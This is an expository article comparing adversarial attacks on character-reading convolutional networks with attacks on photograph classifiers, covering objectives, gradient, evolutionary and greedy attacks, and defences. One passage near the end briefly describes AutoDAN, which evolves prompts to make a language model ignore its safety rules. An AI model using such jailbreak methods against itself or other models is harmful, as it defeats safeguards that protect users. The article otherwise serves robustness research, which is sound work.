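# Adversarial attacks on convolutional networks that read characters, compared with attacks on natural-image classifiers

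## Character images, convolutional networks and adversarial examples

Character recognition is the task of turning a picture of a letter or digit into the symbol it stands for. Bank machines have used convolutional neural networks to read the amounts on cheques since the 1990s, and the same kind of network was later used to classify photographs. In both tasks, a small, carefully chosen change to an image can make the network give a wrong answer while a person still reads the image correctly. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack. They have run many of their experiments on handwritten digits because the images are small and a network learns them quickly. But digits are unusual images, so findings about them may not carry over to photographs.

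### How a network reads a digit

LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories described in 1998, is small enough to follow from input to output. Its input is a grid of pixel brightness values. The first layer slides six 5-by-5 grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At every position, the network multiplies each of the 25 pixel values under the kernel by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The sums from one kernel form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the edge or stroke that the kernel matches.

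The next layer shrinks each map by merging blocks of four neighbouring values, so that the exact position of a stroke matters less. More kernels combine the six maps into sixteen, another layer shrinks these, and the last layers combine information from the whole image into ten outputs, one per digit. The network has about 60,000 adjustable weights. Training sets them by showing the network labelled digits and slightly changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

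LeCun's group scored the ten digits by comparison with stored patterns. Networks of this type now usually end in ten raw scores, the logits, which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. If z₁ to z₁₀ are the logits, the confidence of class i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)),

so the confidences are all positive and add up to 1, and the network's answer is the class with the highest. Suppose an image of a 7 produces a logit of 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The confidence of "7" is then 0.87 and that of "1" is 0.12. If some change to the image lowers the logit of "7" to 4.5 and raises that of "1" to 5.5, the confidence of "1" climbs to 0.71 and the answer flips. An attacker looks for a change to the pixels that does this, often with the same calculus that training applies to the weights.

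### The images

The standard collection of digits is MNIST, assembled in the early 1990s from black-and-white scans of digits written by US census employees and high-school students. In *EMNIST*, Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) extended it to letters from the same archive. They started from 128×128 scans in which every pixel was either black or white, blurred each character slightly, cropped it, centred it in a square and shrank the result to 28×28 pixels. The blurring and shrinking produce the greys in the final image, which lie along the edges of the strokes. According to NIST, the US standards agency that distributes the dataset, the letters portion merges upper and lower case into 26 classes of equal size.

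In *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)*, Magre and Brown (2022) rendered printed characters from Google's font library and processed them following MNIST's steps. Their set of keyboard characters covers 2,990 font styles, and a smaller set has 29,900 images of digits only.

The photographs come from two collections. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 6,000 tiny colour pictures in each of its ten classes. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the part that most researchers use, which consists of hand-labelled photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Researchers shrink these full-resolution photographs before training; *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), for instance, describes shrinking them to 256×256 pixels.

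| Dataset | Content | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| EMNIST Letters | handwritten letters | 28×28, grey | 784 | 26 | 145,600 |
| Typography-MNIST, keyboard set | printed characters | 28×28, grey | 784 | 94 | 274,093 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
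| ImageNet, 2012 challenge | photographs | often 256×256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 | 1,431,167 |

Character images differ visibly from natural images in size and colour, but the distribution of pixel values may matter more. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) gives statistics for 5,000 MNIST digits on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The median is 0, so at least half of all pixels are pure background. The mean is 33.6 and the standard deviation is 78.9. This is within a tenth of 86.2, the largest standard deviation possible with that mean, which would require every pixel to be exactly 0 or 255. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), which first reduced every pixel to 0 or 1, puts the share of background at about 81 per cent.

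In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) plotted histograms of pixel values for MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. The MNIST values clustered at the two ends of the range, while the CIFAR-10 values filled the range between. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) describes the CIFAR-10 values as normally distributed.

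### Kinds of attack

Definitions of an adversarial example vary. The broadest, which *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) quotes from earlier work, covers any input that an attacker designs to make a model produce an incorrect output. In the usual, narrower sense, the attacker alters a real image in a way that would not change the label a person gives it. Most researchers don't check this with people but assume that a small enough change preserves the label. That assumption is safer for a photograph of a dog than for a 3, which one short stroke can turn into an 8.

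A fooling image is a picture that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a class with near certainty. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced such images for convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on ImageNet, in some cases with 99.99 per cent confidence. Because a fooling image is not an altered version of a real image, it has no original label to preserve. It shows that a network can assign high confidence to inputs far from its training data, but it does not measure how small a change can make the network misread a real character.

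An attack is targeted if it must produce one chosen wrong class, called the target class, and untargeted if any wrong class counts as success. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore reported results for each attack on a random target, the easiest target and the most difficult target. A digit has only nine wrong classes to try, but an ImageNet photograph has 999, of which they sampled 100 to save time. Comparing easiest-target results across the two datasets therefore means comparing the easiest of nine targets with the easiest of 100.

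Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute how each pixel affects each logit. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, but can still train a substitute network, attack that one, and hope that the same images fool the original.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under an attack of limited size. Measured robust accuracy can be too high, because a better attack might have succeeded where the one used failed. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

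### Measuring the size of a change

Limiting the size of a change requires a way to measure it, and the literature mostly uses three. For example, a strip of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white, could be changed to 0.3, 0, 0.6 and 1.

- The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
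- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

The budget, written ε, is the largest distance an experiment allows. An L∞ budget of 0.1 would allow every pixel to change, as long as none changed by more than 0.1. An L0 budget of 2 would allow two pixels to go from black to white, but no other pixel to change. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three distances is a perfect measure of what people perceive.

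Attacks on digits are usually given a larger budget than attacks on photographs. A common L∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. Changing every pixel value by the full budget can move a digit an L2 distance of 8.4 but a photograph only 1.7, even though the photograph has about four times as many values. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with it.

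The pixel histograms help to explain why a digit network can withstand the larger perturbations. If the network first binarises its input, setting values below 0.5 to 0 and the rest to 1, a background pixel that an attacker raises from 0 to 0.3 returns to 0, and a stroke pixel lowered from 1 to 0.7 returns to 1. Only the grey pixels along the edges of strokes can flip. In a photograph, many pixels lie near 0.5, so a change of 0.03 pushes many of them across the threshold, and binarisation also discards much of the picture. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) suggests that the near-binary pixels of MNIST make this simple method of achieving robustness in L∞ distance possible. Binarisation does not protect against an attacker who can turn a few pixels fully from black to white.

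### Training against attacks

The defence that recurs most often in this literature is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked versions of its own training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. S is the set of changes δ that the budget permits, and E is the average over images. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The defender then chooses weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss as low as possible, which is the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer computes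 attacks on each batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels as ordinary training data.

If the loss stays small for every change in S, no permitted attack can succeed. Nobody can search all of S, so this guarantee is only as reliable as the inner attack. To test theirs, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each image. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both datasets. This is decent evidence that searches of this type do not miss much, but a different type of search might find changes that produce a higher loss. The guarantee also depends on the choice of S, since a network trained against small changes to every pixel has not been trained against large changes to a few.

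### The 2013 experiments and the question they left

Research on adversarial examples has covered both digits and photographs from the start. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the same year that Battista Biggio and colleagues published related attacks on other classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that would move an image x to a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly, so they used an approximation. On MNIST, ImageNet and images from YouTube, they found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, each barely distinguishable from the original by eye. In their published ImageNet examples, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

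Random noise did far less harm. Digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51 per cent of the time, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large left none correct. Adversarial changes made for one network also worked, to a degree, on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one of them. The resulting images raised the other's error from about 2 per cent to 5.9 per cent, and to 43 per cent when the changes were enlarged by more than half. They also tried an early form of adversarial training on digits, which brought the error on ordinary test images below 1.2 per cent, against 1.6 per cent for a comparable network without it.

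Average change per pixel is a poor measure for comparing attacks on digits and photographs, because the same total change gives a smaller average in a larger image. The average was about 0.06 for the digit networks with two hidden layers and 0.0065 for AlexNet, the convolutional network attacked on ImageNet, a nine- or tenfold difference that makes photographs look more fragile. If both figures follow the same formula, the total L2 distance was roughly 1.6 to 1.8 for the digits and 2.5 for the photographs, which makes the digits look more fragile instead. The comparison is also limited because the attacked digit networks, unlike AlexNet, were not convolutional.

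Later work sharpened the contrast between digits and photographs but did not settle its cause. Ding and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best clean accuracies on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differed by less than 3 percentage points, yet adversarial training had reached a robust accuracy of 89.3 per cent on the digits and 45.8 per cent on the photographs, even though the perturbation budget was much smaller for the photographs. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared the same three architectures trained on each dataset and found the digit versions more robust at almost every stage of training. Robustness might be easier to achieve on digits because of their pixels, because ten digits are simpler to tell apart than ten kinds of object, or both.

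Jacobsen and colleagues call MNIST a poor choice for studying adversarial examples for these reasons, and add that a defence based on such distances is most likely to work there. On that view, failure on digits is a reason to doubt that a defence will protect a photograph classifier, but success on digits is only weak evidence that it will. Results on photographs do not reliably carry over to digits either. A faint pattern that disappears into the texture of a photograph may be obvious on the blank background of a digit, and an attacker who can add a dot or thicken a stroke can make changes that tests with a small L∞ budget do not cover. Researchers therefore have to check, for each attack and defence, whether findings on characters hold for photographs and vice versa.

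## How the confidence of a class becomes the attacker's objective

Someone attacking an image classifier searches for an image that stays close to the original but gets a different label. Altering a few pixels of a 7 usually leaves the label at "7", so the attacker can't tell from the label whether the alteration helped. But almost any alteration changes the confidences slightly. Attackers therefore choose an objective, which is a number that depends on the confidences or the logits, and look for the change that improves it most.

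If x is the original image, δ the change and t the target class, a targeted attack tries to solve

maximise J(x + δ, t) over all δ of size at most ε,

where J is the objective and every pixel must stay between black and white. The simplest J is the confidence of the target class. An untargeted attack lowers the confidence of the true class instead.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that succeeds. They minimised

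size of δ + c × f(x + δ),

where f is a penalty that reaches zero when the network outputs the target class, and the constant c sets how much the penalty counts. If c is too small, the search barely alters the image and the attack fails. If c is too large, the search pays little attention to the size of the change. They therefore tuned c separately for each image.

### Four objectives

The target class has logit zₜ and confidence pₜ. Besides pₜ itself, attackers often use log pₜ as the objective. Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's confidence, so ordinary training software already has the code to compute log pₜ.

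Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used the logarithm of a ratio:

log pₜ − log(sum of the other confidences).

The confidences add up to 1, so those of the other classes sum to 1 − pₜ. Softmax computes each confidence by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the same total, which cancels in the ratio of pₜ to 1 − pₜ. The objective therefore equals zₜ minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(zᵢ) over the other classes.

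Carlini and Wagner's preferred objective is the logit margin, the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others. As a penalty to minimise, it is

f = max(highest other logit − zₜ, −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the target class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ. In a network with ten classes, a lead of 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 0.94, and a lead of 20 guarantees at least 0.99999998.

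The log-ratio and the margin have similar values because the largest logit dominates a sum of exponentials. With ten classes, the log-ratio is never more than log 9, or about 2.2, below the margin. An attacker who sees exact confidences but no logits can still compute the margin, since log pₜ − log pᵢ equals zₜ − zᵢ.

The confidence, its logarithm and the log-ratio all rise and fall together, so they rank any two images in the same order. What differs is how steeply they rise. From the softmax formula,

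log pₜ = zₜ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

If zₜ increases slightly and the other logits stay fixed, log pₜ increases at the rate 1 − pₜ, and pₜ increases at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ).

Suppose a network has three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1. Their confidences are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the second class is the target, the slope of its confidence with respect to its logit is 0.047 × 0.953, or about 0.044, and the slope of its log-confidence is 0.953. If the first logit is 15 instead of 5, the target's confidence and the slope of that confidence both fall to about 0.0000023, which makes the slope about 20,000 times smaller than before. The slope of the log-confidence is then 0.999998.

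| Objective to increase | Value at (5, 2, 1) | Value at (15, 2, 1) | Slope at (5, 2, 1) | Slope at (15, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, pₜ | 0.047 | 0.0000023 | 0.044 | 0.0000023 |
| Log-confidence, log pₜ | −3.07 | −13.0 | 0.953 | 0.999998 |
| Log-ratio, log pₜ − log(1 − pₜ) | −3.02 | −13.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit margin, zₜ − highest other logit | −3 | −13 | 1 | 1 |

The same factor appears when the gradients are taken with respect to the pixels, which the attacker changes, rather than the logits. The gradient of pₜ is pₜ times the gradient of log pₜ. Both point in the same direction, but if pₜ is one in a million, the gradient of pₜ is a million times shorter.

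### When the network is almost certain

Suppose a digit reader outputs the logits 15, 2 and 1 for a clear 7, and the attacker's target is the class with logit 2. Raising the target's logit by one unit is real progress, but it lifts the target's confidence only from about 2 in a million to 6 in a million. To an attacker who follows the raw confidence, the surface looks flat in every direction. If the system reports confidences to four decimal places, it returns 0.0000 before and after the change, and taking the logarithm cannot recover the missing digits.

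Photograph classifiers can be just as confident. Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, in *Evolutionary Algorithm-based images, humanly indistinguishable and adversarial against Convolutional Neural Networks*, list one starting picture for each class of CIFAR-10, and their network gave nine of the ten a confidence above 0.998. The flat surface therefore hinders attacks on confident networks in general, not only on those that read characters.

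The logarithm solves the problem only for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss of the true class, and the slope of that loss shrinks as the true class's confidence approaches 1. In the example, the slope falls from 0.064 to 0.0000031 when 15 replaces 5. An untargeted attack on cross-entropy can therefore stall on the images that the network is most certain about, making the network appear robust.

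Computer arithmetic makes this worse. Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, trains a second network on the confidences of a first, with all logits divided by a constant called the temperature. The second network is then used without this division, which leaves its logits very large. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. With logits of 500, 200 and 100, the second class has a confidence of about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient becomes zero as well.

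In its designers' tests, distillation cut an existing attack's success on digits from 91 per cent at temperature 1 to 0.5 per cent at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits succeeded on every image they tried, and the size of the change it needed did not depend on the temperature, so distillation had mostly just stopped the earlier attack's objective from working.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the same effect on a defended CIFAR-10 network. Its cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and a standard attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective, even though this changes none of the network's answers.

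Multiplying all the logits by a constant also changes the logit margin, so Croce and Hein proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In an untargeted attack with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the true class leads by 3 and the gap is 4, so the rescaled margin is 0.75. It is also 0.75 for logits of 500, 200 and 100. Croce and Hein compared objectives on 43 defended networks, using the best-performing version of the standard attack for each. Average robust accuracy was 54.8 per cent under cross-entropy, 50.4 per cent under the logit margin and 50.5 per cent under the rescaled margin. On individual networks, the plain margin was as much as 21 points worse than the rescaled one and never more than 5 points better.

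Later defences also appeared more robust than they were. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a training method that reweighted the cross-entropy loss and appeared robust until the attacker rescaled the logits. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends choosing the attack loss carefully when a defence uses an unusual training loss.

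Carlini and Wagner made the most direct comparison of objectives on characters, running seven of them on 1,000 images with the same search procedure. With random target digits, the logit margin and cross-entropy both always succeeded, but the logit margin needed less distortion on average (3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy). An objective that pushed the target's raw confidence towards 0.5 succeeded 55 per cent of the time, and one that used the difference between two raw confidences succeeded 44 per cent of the time. The objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

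Their explanation concerns the constant c. Along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its confidence followed an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. They measured a gradient of about one-millionth at the original image and about one-half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the search makes bigger changes than it needs to. They applied this explanation to both cross-entropy and raw confidence, but it fits raw confidence better, because the slope of log pₜ is close to 1 at the start and cross-entropy never failed on their digits.

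### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest way to use an objective. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from a linear model, in which a score is the sum of each pixel value times a weight. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the score rises most when they add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a 784-pixel digit with an average weight magnitude of 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 3.9, more than enough to close the gap of 3 between the top two logits in the earlier example.

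A convolutional network is not linear, but over short distances it behaves enough like a linear model for the same step to work. The untargeted version is

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the true class's cross-entropy loss),

and the targeted version steps in the direction that raises log pₜ. One pass forwards through the network and one backwards supply the gradient. Because the method keeps only the sign of each entry, pₜ and log pₜ produce the same step, unless the gradient of pₜ has been rounded to zero.

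On MNIST with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' attack made a maxout network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers. They defended the large budget by arguing that MNIST images are "essentially binary". On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 96.6 per cent. The two budgets are not directly comparable because preprocessing had changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 images.

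A single large step can overshoot, since the gradient at the original image says little about the network's behaviour further away. The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(gradient at xₖ)).

Here α is the step size, and clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, adds a random starting point. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on digits with random targets, the single-step attack reached the target class for 42 per cent of the images with an average L∞ distance of 0.26, while the iterated attack reached it for all of them with an average distance of 0.19.

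Distillation also stopped the single-step method, at first because the gradients were zero. Dividing the logits by the temperature repairs other attacks but did not restore this one, so an attack can fail for reasons other than vanishing gradients. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the method still failed.

All these methods need the gradient, and computing it normally requires the network's weights. A black-box attacker can instead estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel value slightly and reading the confidences, which takes two queries per value. One step therefore takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and, according to Alzantot and colleagues, 536,406 for a 299×299 colour photograph, although attacks of this kind save queries by estimating only a few entries of the gradient at a time.

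### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary attack needs only the value of the objective, called the fitness. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary attacks and defences, describes the general scheme. The algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, selects parents from it, favouring those with high fitness, combines and randomly alters the parents to produce new candidates, and keeps the best for the next round. Nguyen and colleagues evolved many of their fooling images this way, using the confidence of a class as the fitness.

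GenAttack applies the scheme to adversarial examples and sees the network's confidences but not its logits. In the experiments on digits:

1. It makes six copies of the original image and adds random noise to each, within the budget.
2. It queries the network and computes the log-ratio for each copy. If the best copy already gets the target label, the attack ends.
3. It carries the best copy over unchanged and draws pairs of parents for the other five places.
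4. It builds each child by taking every pixel value from one parent or the other, adds noise to a few pixels at random, clips the result to the budget, and returns to step 2.

Alzantot and colleagues considered using the target's confidence alone, but found it more efficient to reward a fall in the other confidences as well. Because the confidences add up to 1, a rise in the target's confidence already means an equal fall in the total of the others. Any advantage over raw confidence must therefore come from the logarithm, which changes the spacing between candidates' fitness values. GenAttack selects a parent with a probability proportional to exp(fitness/τ), where τ is a constant. Suppose two candidates have target confidences of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and τ is 1. With raw confidence as the fitness, they have practically equal chances of selection. With the log-ratio, the better one is ten times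 as likely to become a parent. The logarithm therefore helps the evolutionary attacker with the flat surface too, which appears here as near-equal chances of selection.

With an L∞ budget of 0.3, GenAttack made the network classify each of the 1,000 digits tested as a randomly chosen target class, with a median of 996 queries. ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients from confidences, succeeded on 98 per cent of digits, with a median of about 2.1 million queries.

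Chitic and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 is slower and more demanding. It starts from 160 identical copies of a photograph, changes colour values by at most 3 out of 255 at a time, and stops only when the target's confidence reaches 0.95. The fitness score increases with that confidence, minus a small penalty for distance from the original. Of 4,500 attacks, 98 per cent succeeded, typically after several hundred to well over a thousand generations, or on the order of 100,000 evaluated images per attack. GenAttack's median on the same dataset was 804 queries, but it could stop as soon as the label changed, and its initial noise could be as large as the attack allowed.

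Chitic and colleagues' progress curves also show the effect of a confident network. The target's confidence rose slowly for most of a run and then quickly. In a separate set of 900 runs, 31 failed. Twenty-two of those started from the same picture of a deer, and the target's confidence was still only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ after 7,000 generations. In the other nine, it stopped just short of 0.95.

The fitness function can also change during an attack. In *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019), the untargeted fitness starts as the highest confidence among the wrong classes minus the confidence of the true class. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for the size of the change only after the first success, so that it does not use queries to reduce changes to images that are still classified correctly.

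Attacks can share an objective but change the image in different ways. *Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) used GenAttack's log-ratio but evolved a set of overlapping transparent circles, triangles or rectangles laid over the photograph, keeping a mutation only if it improved the log-ratio.

### Greedy search, one pixel at a time

A greedy search changes one pixel at a time. At each step it selects the pixel whose change helps the attack most, and it stops when the label flips or the number of changed pixels reaches the L0 limit.

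The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to choose which pixels to change. For each pair of pixels, it computes α, the rate at which the target class's logit rises when both pixels change, and β, the combined rate for all the other logits. Among pairs with a positive α and a negative β, it picks the one with the largest −α × β. It then sets both pixels to an extreme value, which suits images of characters because their pixels are already mostly black or white.

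This rule gives every logit equal weight, even those of classes with no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects this pixel, even though the least likely class's confidence would stay practically zero. Large logits make the problem worse, which is why the version of JSMA that works on logits also failed against distillation, even though its gradients had not vanished.

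Greedy choices are also hard to undo. Carlini and Wagner's attack works in the opposite direction, first allowing every pixel to change and then repeatedly freezing the one that contributes least. For random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the logit version of JSMA. JSMA's search over pairs of pixels also becomes slow for large images. Each step would take about 2³⁶ calculations on a 299×299 colour photograph.

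An attacker without gradients can search greedily, trying each pixel in turn and keeping the change that moves the confidence most. For an MNIST digit, this takes 784 queries per step, which is feasible. SCAR, an attack on black-and-white characters, refines this idea. The one-pixel attack instead uses evolutionary search to choose the pixel's position and value.

### When the system returns only a label or a string

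| Method | What the attacker must observe |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method and its iterated form | gradients, from the network's weights or estimated from many confidences |
| Evolutionary search with confidence as fitness | confidences |
| JSMA | gradients of all the logits |
| Greedy trial of single pixels | confidences |

Many systems return none of these things. If the output is only a label, every objective in this section becomes a step function, with one value for failure and another for success, so the attacker can't see small improvements.

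The attacker can then minimise distance from the original image instead of confidence, and can compute that distance without the network. The search starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and moves it closer while checking that the label stays wrong. Dong and colleagues describe two evolutionary attacks that need only the top label: SparseEvo, which minimises the number of changed pixels, and EvoIBA, which minimises the L2 distance near the boundary between two classes. They see the field moving from attacks that use scores to attacks that use fewer queries and less feedback.

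An attacker can also roughly estimate the target class's score through repeated queries. If the attacker makes a hundred copies of an image and adds fresh random noise to each, the share that get the target label rises as the image approaches that class. This takes a hundred queries per candidate image and gives no guidance when no copy gets the target label. A substitute network avoids the problem by providing its own gradients.

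A string, such as the text read from a scanned line, contains more information than a single label, so the attacker can count how many characters differ from the true text or from the desired one. Most small changes to the image leave the string unchanged, so the count changes in jumps. Dong and colleagues' survey includes an attack on speech recognition, where the output is also a string. The attack balances the error in the transcript against how similar the altered recording sounds to the original.

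Attackers still use confidence wherever a system reveals it. The survey's table of representative attacks includes GenAttack's log-ratio for images and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts intended to make a language model ignore its safety rules and uses the probability of a desired reply as the fitness. The logarithm of the target's probability thus serves much the same purpose in AutoDAN as in an attack that makes a classifier misread a digit.

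### What high confidence in a wrong class means

A confidence of 0.99 in "3" means that the logit for "3" is well above the other nine, not that the image resembles a 3. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the logits 5, 2 and 1 give exactly the same confidences as −95, −98 and −99. An ordinary digit classifier also cannot output "none of these", because its ten confidences must add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classified an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white one as an 8.

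Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with 10,000 images of random noise. A maxout network trained on MNIST gave some digit a confidence above 0.5 for 98.35 per cent of them, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8 per cent. Nearly half of these false digits were 5s and none were 8s, so the results reflected the network's particular weights more than anything in the noise. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 93.4 and 84.4 per cent. Adversarial training on digits cut the error under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

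A network can misread characters without being confident in its answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns. Their attack made it misread 55.4 per cent of the digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean digits. It gave no false positives on the noise. However, such networks cope poorly with ordinary variation in handwriting.

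Images with similar confidence can also have different logits. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found higher average logits for correctly classified MNIST digits than for adversarial ones, but most of this difference disappeared after softmax. One suggested reason for the difference in logits is that an attack can raise the target class's confidence more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising the target's own.

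An attack that continues after it succeeds can raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples for a photograph classifier through two iterative attacks. The top confidence reached 1 and stayed there, while the top logit kept rising. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) concluded that softmax confidence is a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength.

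An attacker still has reasons to want a large lead for the target class. If a system passes uncertain characters to a human, a wrong answer with low confidence will be sent for review. A large lead also helps an adversarial example fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit networks on separate halves of MNIST, attacked one and tested the results on the other. The success rate rose steadily as they increased the minimum lead κ from 0 to 20, and was close to 100 per cent at 20. When the second network had been defensively distilled, they needed a κ of 40.

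## The same attack run on characters and on photographs

In a paired study, researchers run the same attack on a network that reads characters and a network that classifies photographs. Any difference in the results cannot come from the choice of attack, but it can come from the networks, image sizes, number of classes or measure of success. The best-known paired studies seem to contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues found a digit reader far easier to fool than a photograph classifier, but Carlini and Wagner found digit readers harder to fool, as did Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*.

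### Fooling images evolved from noise

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, a version of LeNet with an error rate of 0.94 per cent on MNIST and AlexNet, which misclassifies 42.6 per cent of photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fooling images don't have to resemble an original, so the only aim was to raise the network's confidence in a class.

Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, evolves images for all the classes at once. It keeps an archive with one champion per class, the image that has so far received the highest confidence in that class. Each step has three parts:

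1. The algorithm picks an image from the archive at random and mutates a copy of it.
2. The network computes the copy's confidence in every class.
3. The copy replaces the champion of every class in which it scores higher.

An image evolved for one class can therefore become the best one found so far for another, so progress on one class can help with the others.

They stored the images in two ways. The direct encoding lists every pixel value, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a 256×256 colour picture. Each number starts at a random value and initially has a 10 per cent chance of mutating, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

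The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness or colour. Evolution changes this network rather than the pixels, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. The network's functions tend to produce regular patterns. A bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate, for instance, makes the left and right halves mirror each other. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used the same encoding to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise, so Nguyen and colleagues hoped it would produce recognisable images here too.

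| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, digits | pattern-based | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, photographs | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, photographs | pattern-based | 5,000 | 88.11% |

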